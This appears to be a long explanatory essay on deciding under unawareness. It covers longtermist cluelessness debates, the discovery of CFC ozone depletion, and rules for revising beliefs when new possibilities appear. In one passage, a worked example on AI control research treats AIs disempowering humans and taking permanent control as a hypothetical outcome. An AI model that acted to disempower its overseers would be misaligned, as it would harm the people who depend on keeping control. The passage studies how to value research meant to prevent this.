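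National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation now requires either a cost-benefit analysis of a rule or a reasoned explanation of why the expected impact or the safety need makes one unnecessary. The department can adopt a rule whose assessed costs exceed its benefits if it explains why. But for each significant new regulation, it must identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke, which makes it harder to take precautions against an unproven danger.

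The circular's advice to consider more research resembles the modified precautionary principle, but its effect depends on whether the hazardous activity continues during the research. Grant and Quiggin's regulator delays a project that does not yet exist, so nobody is exposed to its hazards while she waits. An agency that delays a safety rule usually lets the activity continue. If the activity has a catastrophic hazard that nobody has noticed, people remain exposed to it until the research is finished, and waiting is no longer a secure rule.

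## Giving for the far future: whether unknown effects can be valued

Policymakers and regulators mostly weigh effects over years or decades. Some donors want the best consequences for everyone who will ever live, and for them the effects nobody has thought of may matter more than all the others. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The main argument for it is that far more people, and perhaps other beings, may live in the future than are alive now.

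In *On Cluelessness*, a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, Buhler imagines Lola, a longtermist who may donate to a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering. The effects over the next century are a tiny part of what she cares about. She also needs to know how her donation would change the chance of wars over resources, the resilience of ecosystems and, through these, the chance of human extinction. She has probably not thought of the effects that matter most. Buhler calls this *determinative unawareness*: whether an action is good or bad depends mainly on possibilities the person is not, or cannot be, aware of.

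Someone who takes a painkiller for a headache also causes countless effects that he can't foresee, but hardly any of them affect whether he feels better this afternoon, which is all he wants. Suppose he values relief at 5 and assigns a probability of 0.001 to some unlisted effect on his health with a utility between −100 and 100. Taking the painkiller is then worth between about 4.9 and 5.1. Lola may also value the known effects of her donation at 5. But if she assigns a probability of 0.5 to an unlisted effect with the same range of utilities, her donation is worth between −47.5 and 52.5 compared with doing nothing.

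### Two replies from longtermists

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) illustrate the problem using the example of would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would probably not have considered the value of hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions. Greaves and MacAskill nevertheless think that conscious unawareness requires no major change to expected-utility reasoning. They give two main arguments, which they repeat in a 2025 chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.

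One argument is that unawareness of details is like an ordinary lack of information. Someone who bets on a coin would bet differently if she knew how it would land, but that doesn't make her bet irrational. Similarly, Lola might change her mind if she split one of her possibilities into more specific ones, but her choice can still be rational given what she has thought of. The other argument is that she can cover possibilities missing from her list with a catch-all, as the policymaker did for geoengineering.

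In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) replies that the gambler can at least describe the outcomes she is weighing. But Lola cares about the welfare of every being over the whole future, and a description such as "geoengineering makes war more likely" leaves almost all of that welfare unspecified. She therefore can't say what she would gain and what she would give up.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that unawareness can change which probabilities and utilities are reasonable, but deny that it changes the structure of the calculation. They also claim that their own figures remain reasonable once we allow for unawareness. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century at 0.1 per cent or more, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent it in at least 1 per cent of cases, so the spending would reduce the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. On their main estimate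 of the future population, each $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone can defend figures like these, because Lola can't use a catch-all column until she has a value to put in it.

### Looking for a value

If Lola had a record of similar decisions, she could estimate the value of the catch-all from past surprises. Buhler objects that longtermists have no such record, since nobody has seen how a donation turned out over a million years. Any definite value would then be arbitrary, and Lola could defend −50 as easily as +50.

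Some gifts have lasted for centuries. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, and by 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Buhler answers that leaving a mark on the future is much easier than making it better. As a closer comparison, the writer Brian Tomasik suggests that an altruist in 1800 might have guessed that world peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection would matter, and that promoting them may still be among the best options today. Buhler doubts that we know even this much about the past two centuries. Even if we did, we would know only how such efforts had worked out so far, over a small part of the period Lola cares about.

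Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) includes a catch-all estimate for "unforeseen" human-caused risks. Ord, a philosopher, estimates a chance of about 1 in 30 that these will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He gives the same estimate for engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 6 for all risks combined. His table also lists "other" human-caused risks, at about 1 in 50. This entry presumably covers known dangers that the book discusses but the table does not list separately, such as permanent totalitarian rule.

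Ord reached these figures by judgement, without a formal model, and warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For unforeseen risks, that gives a range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. Ord supports this entry by arguing that scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of the human-caused ones, and he sees no slowdown in the discovery of new risks. His 2024 update, *The Precipice Revisited*, discusses climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, but gives no new figure for either entry.

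The "unforeseen" estimate avoids part of Buhler's objection because it covers only dangers that end in existential catastrophe. Since the kind of outcome is already fixed, Ord has to supply only a probability. Lola must also judge whether her donation would raise or lower that probability, and by how much. She cares about unforeseen benefits and lesser harms as well, and the estimate leaves these out.

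### Why good and bad surprises may not cancel

Lola might assume that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, and decide on the known effects alone. Greaves and MacAskill accept this kind of reasoning for trivial choices. Going shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday may eventually change which people are born, but the evidence that a trip will lead to an unusually good or bad person is the same for both days, so it is reasonable to expect no difference.

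Lola has different kinds of reasons to expect good and bad unforeseen effects from geoengineering. Steele and Stefánsson note that the unforeseen effects of major technologies have tended to be disruptive. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, add that harming people is easier than benefiting them, so accidental effects are more likely to be harmful. But Lola may also be biased against taking action and so quicker to notice arguments against the campaign, in which case the arguments she has missed would tend to favour it. In 2016 Greaves introduced the term *complex cluelessness* for situations in which someone has reasons to expect better unforeseen effects from each option and no clear way to weigh them. The unknown effects would cancel only if these different reasons had exactly equal weight, and Lola has no grounds for assuming that.

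Lola cannot simply correct for her bias either. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that the possibilities people think of are a biased sample, because they depend on what people find interesting, what they happen to read and whom they talk to. Many donors also like to act, which would bias them in the opposite direction from the bias Lola suspects in herself. To correct for her bias, she would need to know the overall effect of all these influences, including on possibilities she cannot describe.

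### Calculating with many values at once

If no single value is defensible, Lola could calculate with all the defensible ones. DiGiovanni's *unawareness-inclusive expected value* works as follows:

1. List the hypotheses you are aware of, such as "AIs with bad goals take over", and add a catch-all.
2. Divide each hypothesis into rough, more specific versions. In one version, the AIs fill the reachable universe with paperclips. In another, they leave 1 per cent of it to humans.
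3. Give each version a value, and collect the probability distributions over the versions that are compatible with your evidence. One distribution might give these two versions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another might give them 0.2 and 0.8.
4. Calculate the option's expected value under every distribution.

If *P* is the set of distributions, the result for option A is the set of its expected values, one for each distribution *p* in *P*:

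UEV(A) = {EVₚ(A) : *p* ∈ *P*}.

Option A is better than option B only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution. If A has the higher expected value under some distributions and B does under others, the options are *incomparable*. Unlike maxmin expected utility, this rule often leaves options unranked.

DiGiovanni applies the method to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad goals. The table shows two calculations that use the same effects on probability but assign different values to one outcome. In each of the first three rows, someone's values become permanent and their civilisation spreads into space.

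| Long-run outcome | Change in probability | Value in calculation 1 | Value in calculation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that have disempowered humans are in charge | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairly benevolent humans are in charge | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Fairly malevolent humans are in charge | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

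The research does good if a future run by benevolent humans is worth more than about 1.42, roughly twice the value of one run by AIs. The gap must be this large because only half of the probability taken from the AI future goes to the human one, and most of the rest goes to outcomes worth nothing. In another pair of calculations, the research reduces the chance of the AI future by 0.002. The net effect is +0.001 if benevolent humans take over in all of those cases, and −0.0003 if something else, such as a great-power war, happens in four-fifths of them.

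DiGiovanni admits that these numbers are made up, and argues that replacing an arbitrary range with a single guess would be even more arbitrary. That seems right, but the example does not show that the ranges should be so wide. Given the other figures in the table, anyone confident that the human future is worth more than 1.42 would get a clear answer. DiGiovanni's case for wide ranges rests on the biased sample of possibilities and on how little we can learn about the future's value, even from a careful description of it.

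DiGiovanni concludes that a donor should suspend judgment about which option has the best consequences overall. Doing nothing is also incomparable with the alternatives, so this conclusion doesn't favor it. Concern for everyone's welfare over all time would give the donor no reason to choose one option over another, but the donor could still act on other reasons, such as compassion, honesty or loyalty to people close to them.

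Suppose Lola learns that the campaign will also create a few local jobs, a benefit worth 1. The value of donating would then lie between −46.5 and 53.5, so the comparison would remain unsettled. Buhler calls this *insensitivity to mild sweetening*, a term taken from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield. If the good and bad effects had balanced exactly, Lola would have been indifferent, and any added benefit would have favored donating. To decide, she needs either a much larger benefit or evidence that narrows the range.

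### Is suspending judgment too sceptical?

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities is broad enough to undermine longtermism. They calculate that $100 spent on AI safety would save only 0.001 lives in expectation if the expected number of future people were only 10¹⁴, the chance of an AI catastrophe were only 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that risk. They call this combination unreasonable. DiGiovanni replies that they understate the potential for such spending to backfire. All three figures concern the size of the benefit, so reducing them can bring it close to zero but cannot make it negative.

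*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay from August 2026, argues that we can reasonably expect a nuclear war to be bad overall, and that we should be more confident of this than of all DiGiovanni's premises together. It adds that one probability may be best supported even if we have no method for finding it. The essay also proposes a *value correlation thesis*, which holds that actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run.

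A commenter on the essay imagines someone who sincerely thinks a nuclear war would be for the best, because the survivors would be more careful or because aliens with better values would eventually replace humanity. People reliably judge the danger of jumping off cliffs because evolution weeded out those who misjudged it, but nothing comparable has corrected their judgments about the whole future. The essay's author replies that induction and basic moral beliefs also rest on judgments that a sceptic can contest, so excluding such judgments would leave us with hardly any beliefs.

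This answer is persuasive about nuclear war, where almost all the visible effects are terrible. It helps less with a choice between two charities that both look beneficial. Under the value correlation thesis, Lola should prefer the one with better visible effects, but if the correlation is weak, that advantage may be only a mild sweetening. Nobody has been able to measure the correlation over the periods that matter to her.

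Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to requiring unanimity. If 999 distributions favour A and one favours B, DiGiovanni's rule treats the options as incomparable, just as it would if the distributions were evenly divided. Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges of expected value by the sum of their half-widths. If A's expected value ranges from −40 to 60 and B's from −50 to 50, the midpoints are 10 and 0, each half-width is 50, and the result is 10/100 = 0.1 in A's favour.

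The essay shared second place in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (2026), the Effective Altruism Forum's prize announcement, reports that the competition drew 76 entries and did not significantly change the judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this is weak evidence that the argument withstood the criticism. The announcement includes a more useful objection to Vinding, that the boundaries of the ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. If the upper limit for A were 20 instead of 60, its midpoint would be −10 and the formula would favour B.

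### Gifts that keep options open

Lola could look for a gift that does well whatever the unknown effects turn out to be. Longtermists often suggest reducing the risk of extinction, because this leaves later generations free to decide what to do with the future. DiGiovanni assesses such proposals with two tests devised by the researcher Anni Leskelä. A gift has *outcome robustness* if achieving its aim would be good once we count every effect. It has *implementation robustness* if it would advance that aim without causing something worse.

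Survival passes the outcome test only if future people would do more good than harm. Whether they would may depend on how they treat animals and digital minds, and on what other civilisations would do if humanity died out. Attempts to prevent extinction can also fail the implementation test. For example, AI safety research might make companies complacent about the risks.

Greaves and MacAskill have a good reply to the first of these doubts. If AI systems or a dictator took permanent control, a large civilisation might still exist for a very long time. A donor could then try to improve that civilisation without assuming that humanity's survival is good. Buhler answers that trying to prevent a bad permanent regime would surely also affect the chance of extinction, which brings back the question of whether survival is good.

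Buhler also describes evidence that would answer the question. Suppose researchers discovered that civilisations that do more harm than good tend to die out before industrialising. Humanity has passed that stage, so its survival would probably be good, even if nobody could foresee what later generations would do. Nobody has discovered this, but the example shows that unawareness need not make the far future impossible to judge.

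### Leaving the decision to later generations

Lola could also pay for research, or save her money for people who know more. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a sceptic must then show both that nothing anyone could do now would appreciably change the expected value of the far future and that research almost certainly won't discover anything that would. They suggest a public fund that waits for a good opportunity. Even a 90 per cent chance that governments would misuse the fund within a century amounts to a risk of about 2 per cent a year, and Greaves and MacAskill expect investment returns to exceed that.

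*Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why a clueless donor should want to give future decision-makers more power, since they might use it badly. This is a serious problem for the fund. When Greaves and MacAskill compare risks and returns, they treat misuse as a loss of money, but if misuse did active harm, a larger fund could do more harm.

dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, offers a defence of learning by doing. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and ran its simulations, in which agents repeatedly chose between ten projects of unknown value and a safe option worth 0. One agent picked at random among options it could not compare. It learned from the results and did as well as an agent with precise probabilities. Another chose the safe option whenever it could not compare, and in 300 runs it never tried a project. But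 when the agents chose only once and received no feedback, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

DiGiovanni replies to dan.pandori that the argument for suspending judgment never favoured the safe option. Discovering some new considerations is also much easier than discovering all those that could reverse the verdict. Lola can find out within a few years whether the campaign changed a law or funded useful research. But she will get no feedback in her lifetime on the effects that matter most to her, so her position is closer to the simulation in which best guesses did no better than chance.

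### Setting aside effects one cannot judge

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the decision rule to "bracketing", which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding on the rest. In the bottom-up version, the donor considers each affected person separately, ignores those for whom she can't tell which option is better, and adds up the effects on the others. In the top-down version, she looks for the largest groups for which she can compare the total effects.

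The two versions can give different results. Suppose Lola knows only that the probability of state 1 is between 0.1 and 0.9. The table shows how much better or worse option A is than option B for three people.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −8 |
| Ben | −8 | +10 |
| Cleo | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **+1** | **+1** |

Lola can't tell whether A or B is better for Ana, or which is better for Ben, because both answers depend on the probability of state 1. A is certainly worse for Cleo. Bottom-up bracketing therefore recommends B, although A gives a higher total in both states. Top-down bracketing considers all three people together and recommends A. A supporter of the bottom-up version can reply that Cleo is the only person with a clear reason to object to either option.

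Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that both versions can produce cyclic rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They respond that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices prevents anyone from exploiting the cycle to leave the donor worse off. They also argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future. Lola might then leave distant generations out of her assessment and fund malaria nets, because she can judge their effects on children alive today.

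This recommendation depends on Lola being unable to judge the effects on each distant person, and whether she can judge them depends on how she identifies those people. Andreas Mogensen, another of the competition's judges, suggests giving the name "Twiggy" to whoever would occupy a certain place in the future if Lola chose B. Choosing A is then guaranteed to be worse for Twiggy, so Lola is no longer clueless about at least one distant person. She could invent a similar name for someone who would exist only if she chose A. To use bracketing, she would first have to decide which of these descriptions pick out people whose interests count separately.

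## The ozone layer: revising beliefs after an unimagined danger appears

When people discover a danger that was missing from their list, they have to decide how likely it is and how to revise their other probabilities. If the new danger is incompatible with everything already on the list, they must take its probability from the old possibilities and decide how much to take from each.

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer. For more than forty years, companies sold refrigerants that could destroy this ozone, and nobody had thought of the danger.

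### A refrigerant that seemed safe

Early domestic refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. Around 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace them. Midgley inhaled a CFC in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

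In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected a CFC in the air over the Atlantic. Since the gas came only from industry, he thought it might help to track how air moves around the world. In 1973 he and two colleagues published the measurements and added that the compounds posed no conceivable hazard, but they had not thought of the danger to the ozone layer.

The chemist Sherwood Rowland heard about the measurements and wondered what eventually happened to the gas. He and Mario Molina gave the answer in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974). Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom can then take part in a cycle:

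Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Scientists had already worried about a similar cycle involving nitrogen oxides from supersonic aircraft. As with the greenhouse effect, the component ideas were available before anyone combined them. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) issued its first global statement on the risks of ozone depletion a year later (WMO, 2025).

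Scientists spent the next decade arguing about how large the loss would be. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that, if emissions continued, the eventual loss of global ozone would be roughly 7 per cent (1976 report), 16 per cent (1979), 5 to 9 per cent (1982) and 2 to 4 per cent (1984). The estimates changed largely because laboratories remeasured the speeds of the reactions. Scientists were revising the estimated size of a danger they already knew about, and by 1984 it looked smaller than it had ten years earlier.

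### The hole over Antarctica

In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their Halley research station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to below 200. (Dobson units measure the total ozone overhead, and 300 units would make a layer 3 millimetres thick at ground level.) The station had begun its measurements in the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer.

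Satellites then showed that the thinning covered the whole continent. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives each year's lowest reading, which fell from 194 units in 1979 to 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. Before 1979 scientists had never seen a value below 220. NASA's software had flagged the very low readings as possible errors, and the agency's scientists were still checking them when the British results appeared.

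The models behind the falling estimates could not have predicted such a loss, because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. In the Antarctic winter, strong winds form a polar vortex that isolates the air inside it, which becomes so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine from CFCs is normally held in compounds that do not attack ozone, but on the cloud particles these compounds react with each other and release chlorine in a form that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone within weeks.

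Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed reactions of this kind in 1986. Other scientists suspected that changes in the winds or the solar cycle had caused the ozone loss. In 1987 research aircraft flying from Chile found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was lowest, which strongly supported the chemical explanation. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, on 16 September that year, before the flight team had published its results.

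Neither discovery came from a search for the danger it revealed. Rowland and Molina wanted to know where a gas went, and the staff at Halley were continuing long-running routine measurements. Scientists who were looking for ozone loss expected a gradual global decline, mostly high in the stratosphere, but the hole formed lower down, over one continent and within one season.

### The recovery so far

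The treaty has led to a ban on nearly 99 per cent of ozone-destroying chemicals (Braun, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*, 2023). WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). The next assessment, whose full report is due at the end of 2026, will also cover how injecting aerosols into the stratosphere would affect ozone (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

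The Antarctic ozone hole in 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex and reports that the long-term recovery is on track. The scientist Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 levels, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

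Recovery may still take longer than the 2022 assessment expected. The treaty exempted ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because experts thought that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study that found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent of the chemicals escape. At current rates, these emissions could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. The experts had thought of these leaks but underestimated them, so they need only correct their estimate. More recently, experts have identified other threats, such as debris from satellites that burn up on re-entry.

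### Was each discovery an expansion or a refinement?

Suppose an engineer in 1930 lists two possibilities for the new refrigerant: "safe", with probability 0.90, and "toxic leak", with probability 0.10. Whether the 1974 discovery expands or refines this list depends on what she meant by "safe". If she meant that the refrigerant would do no serious harm, "safe" rules out ozone loss, so the list expands. (For simplicity, suppose that a toxic leak and ozone loss cannot both happen.) If she meant only that nobody would be poisoned, a "safe" refrigerant could still cause ozone loss, so the discovery refines that possibility. In 1930 she had no reason to distinguish these meanings, because poisoning and fire were the only harms she had in mind.

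By 1985 most scientists already had "CFCs reduce ozone" on their lists of possibilities, so the polar hole looks like a refinement of that possibility. Someone who gave ozone loss a probability of 0.20 could split this into 0.15 for slow global thinning and 0.05 for a sudden polar loss, and leave everything else unchanged. But a modeller who had listed only specific forecasts, such as a gradual loss of 2 to 4 per cent or of 5 to 9 per cent, would have had to expand the list, because the hole fitted none of them. It seems reasonable to call 1974 an expansion and 1985 a refinement for most of the people involved, though the labels depend on how finely each person had divided up the possibilities.

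The two discoveries also rested on different evidence. In 1974 Molina and Rowland had a theoretical argument but no observed loss of ozone. In 1985 scientists had the measurements first and had to imagine the mechanism afterwards. The measurements were a reason to raise the total probability of ozone loss, even without a new idea about how it happened.

### Keeping the old ratios

The standard rule for learning from evidence is *conditionalisation*. If someone learns that E is true, her new probability for any proposition B should be her old probability for B given E:

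P(B | E) = P(B and E) / P(E).

She drops the possibilities that E rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. The rule only redistributes probability among possibilities she has already considered, so it cannot add a new possibility to her list.

In 2013 Karni and Vierø proposed a counterpart for awareness growth, which they call *reverse Bayesianism*. A new possibility may take probability from the old ones, but it must leave their ratios unchanged. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that already had some probability, and P⁺ stands for the probabilities after the discovery, then

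P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

If the engineer gives ozone loss a probability of 0.20, the probabilities of the old possibilities must sum to 0.80. "Safe" falls from 0.90 to 0.72 and "toxic leak" from 0.10 to 0.08, so "safe" is still nine times as likely. If she later learned that CFCs do not harm ozone, conditionalisation would restore her original probabilities of 0.72/0.80 = 0.90 for "safe" and 0.08/0.80 = 0.10 for "toxic leak". The rule is thus conditionalisation in reverse, going from a shorter list of possibilities to a longer one, but it does not determine the figure of 0.20.

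Both rules are conservative and leave unchanged anything the new information does not directly affect. This works well for the tenant in Steele and Stefánsson who realises that her landlord might sell the flat. If she thought her new neighbours were twice as likely to be noisy as quiet, she should still think so, because a sale has no bearing on how noisy they are.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. Suppose someone discovers new states, but her preferences among her options, considered only in the old states, stay the same. Then the ratios between her probabilities for the old states also stay the same. In their 2013 model, people always assume their list of states is complete, however often it has grown. Their later model drops this assumption, adds a utility of the unknown, and includes the earlier rule as a special case.

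### Discoveries that favour one old possibility over another

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever a new possibility bears on the comparison between old ones. In their example, nineteenth-century physicists had views about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. When they learned of Einstein's special theory of relativity, it rightly changed how confident they were in one answer relative to the other.

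In a more everyday example, a man's partner claims to be working late but turns up at his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. Suppose he had given an affair a probability of 0.8 and an innocent friendship 0.2. He now gives the party a probability of 0.5, all of which counts towards friendship, and divides the other 0.5 between affair and friendship in the old ratio. An affair then has a probability of 0.4 and friendship 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The affair was four times as likely as friendship and is now less likely, though he has done nothing irrational.

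One could defend the rule by saying that "they are having an affair" is a different proposition once he has thought of the party, so he has not changed his mind about the old one. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and the rule would then apply to few real changes of mind. Another defence is that his beliefs change in two steps. He first adds the party without changing the old ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens to prompt the second step. That seems right about the party, where a single remark causes the whole change. The two-step account fits the ozone hole better, because the Antarctic measurements were evidence in their own right.

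### Awareness Rigidity and the coin with two designs

The surprise party suggests a weaker rule. If the man sets the party aside, an affair still has a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, as it did before. Steele and Stefánsson call this condition *Awareness Rigidity*. Let T\* be the narrowest description, in the new terms, of what used to cover every possibility. The rule is then

P⁺(A | T\*) = P(A).

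In this example T\* is "there is no party". Steele and Stefánsson think defenders of reverse Bayesianism really have this principle in mind.

Awareness Rigidity fails when a discovery refines every possibility at once. Someone knows that her local cinema is showing a foreign film and thinks a thriller and a comedy equally likely. She then realises that the language might be simple or difficult. The owner is simple-minded, so she expects simple language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose she gives simple language a probability of 0.8, and thinks the chance of a thriller is 0.7 if the language is simple and 0.2 if it is difficult. Her probability for a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Awareness Rigidity would require it to stay at 0.5, because the old possibilities still cover everything.

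The philosopher Anna Mahtani's counterexample involves a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead, and you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.1. Under Reverse Bayesianism, you would reduce heads and lion to 0.45 each, but a fair coin still has a 0.5 chance of landing heads. Stonehenge's 0.1 should come entirely from lion, which falls to 0.4. Awareness Rigidity fails too, because the probability of lion, given that the coin shows either heads or a lion, is now 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, instead of 0.5.

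The refrigerant may be the same kind of case. The engineer had treated "nobody is poisoned" and "no serious harm" as equivalent, much as you had treated tails and the lion. If learning about ozone doesn't change her view of leaks, the 0.20 should come entirely from "no serious harm".

| | Before | Old ratios kept | Taken only from "no serious harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
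| Toxic leak | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ozone loss | not listed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ratio of the first two | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

The chemistry supports the last column. CFCs are harmless to breathe largely because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. A more reactive refrigerant might have been more poisonous but less of a threat to ozone. The 1974 discovery was therefore no reason to think leaks less dangerous, although an engineer who kept the old ratios would have cut their probability by a fifth.

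Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule governs how people should revise their beliefs when their awareness grows, because there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that a discovery affects and those it does not. They find that reverse Bayesianism holds for a given pair of possibilities if the discovery favours neither one and each keeps its old probability once the new possibility is set aside. But they point out that the result follows logically from these conditions, so it gives no independent guidance. They also leave open whether Awareness Rigidity can ever fail in a pure expansion.

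### Other views, and an experiment

Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion in *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows?* He examines the arguments that philosophers use to defend conditionalisation. These arguments all support the same rule for responding to new evidence, but they support several different rules for responding to awareness growth, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less tightly than our response to new evidence.

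In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no new rule, because all awareness growth is refinement. On this view, the engineer's list would have included a catch-all from the start. Suppose she had given "safe" 0.675, "toxic leak" 0.075 and the catch-all 0.25. In 1974 she could have moved 0.20 from the catch-all to ozone loss and left her other probabilities alone. This revision is easy only for someone who had already set aside the right amount of probability for the unknown. A new rule would be most useful to an engineer who suspected nothing and so had no such reserve.

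*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) reports two preregistered experiments on how people revise their beliefs after events they had not foreseen. Participants did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism, and they followed it more closely than ordinary Bayesian updating. They also did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reason to foresee one. The result is compatible with Steele and Stefánsson's criticism, since they accept that the old ratios should stay the same when a surprise has no bearing on the comparison. Testing whether people know when to abandon the rule would require surprises like the one in Mahtani's second coin design.

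### Expecting to think of something new

The rules so far apply after a discovery. Someone who is consciously unaware can also ask beforehand how a discovery is likely to change her mind. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle for this situation, which they call *Awareness Reflection*: if you predict that you will gain awareness by a certain time and that nothing else will change, your present probabilities should equal the ones you now expect to have then. "Expect" here means an average. If you might end up with any of the probability functions P₁⁺ to Pₙ⁺, and the chance of ending up with the *i*th is qᵢ, then

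P(A) = q₁P₁⁺(A) + … + qₙPₙ⁺(A).

Their example is a person deciding whether to go to the beach. She assigns probability 0.4 to sunny weather, 0.4 to cloudy weather, and 0.2 to a catch-all for any other kind of weather. The missing possibility is mist, which she cannot think of. If she expects to assign the catch-all more than 0.2 once she can describe it, she should assign it more than 0.2 now. Her later self will be just as rational and well informed, and aware of more possibilities, so she has no reason to disagree with that later judgment.

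Awareness Reflection does not require her to keep her old ratios. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to end up with 0.6 for sunny and 0.2 for cloudy or the reverse. The average for each is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which matches her current probability, so she satisfies the principle. Yet she is certain to violate reverse Bayesianism, because she will consider one kind of weather three times as likely as the other. If she dislikes this uncertainty about her future beliefs, she may choose differently from someone who expects to stay at 0.4.

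Steele and Stefánsson support the principle with a betting argument. In the simplest case, a person now gives sunny weather a probability of 0.4 but is certain that she will give it 0.3 once her awareness grows. A bookmaker sells her a bet that pays 1 if it is sunny, for her fair price of 0.4, and later buys it back for her new fair price of 0.3. She loses 0.1 whatever the weather.

If she is less certain about her later beliefs, the bookmaker needs side bets. Suppose she thinks there is a one-half chance that she will end up giving sunny weather 0.3, but even on the assumption that she will, she now gives it 0.4. The bookmaker sells her three bets, each at a price she considers fair:

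- For 0.20, a bet that pays 1 if she ends up at 0.3 and it is sunny.
- For 0.20, a bet that pays 0.4 if she does not end up at 0.3.
- For 0.05, a bet that pays 0.1 if she does end up at 0.3.

If she does not end up at 0.3, she wins 0.40 from the second bet. If she does end up at 0.3, she wins 0.10 from the third bet, and the bookmaker pays her 0.30 for a bet on sunny weather that cancels her first one. Either way, she has paid 0.45 and received 0.40.

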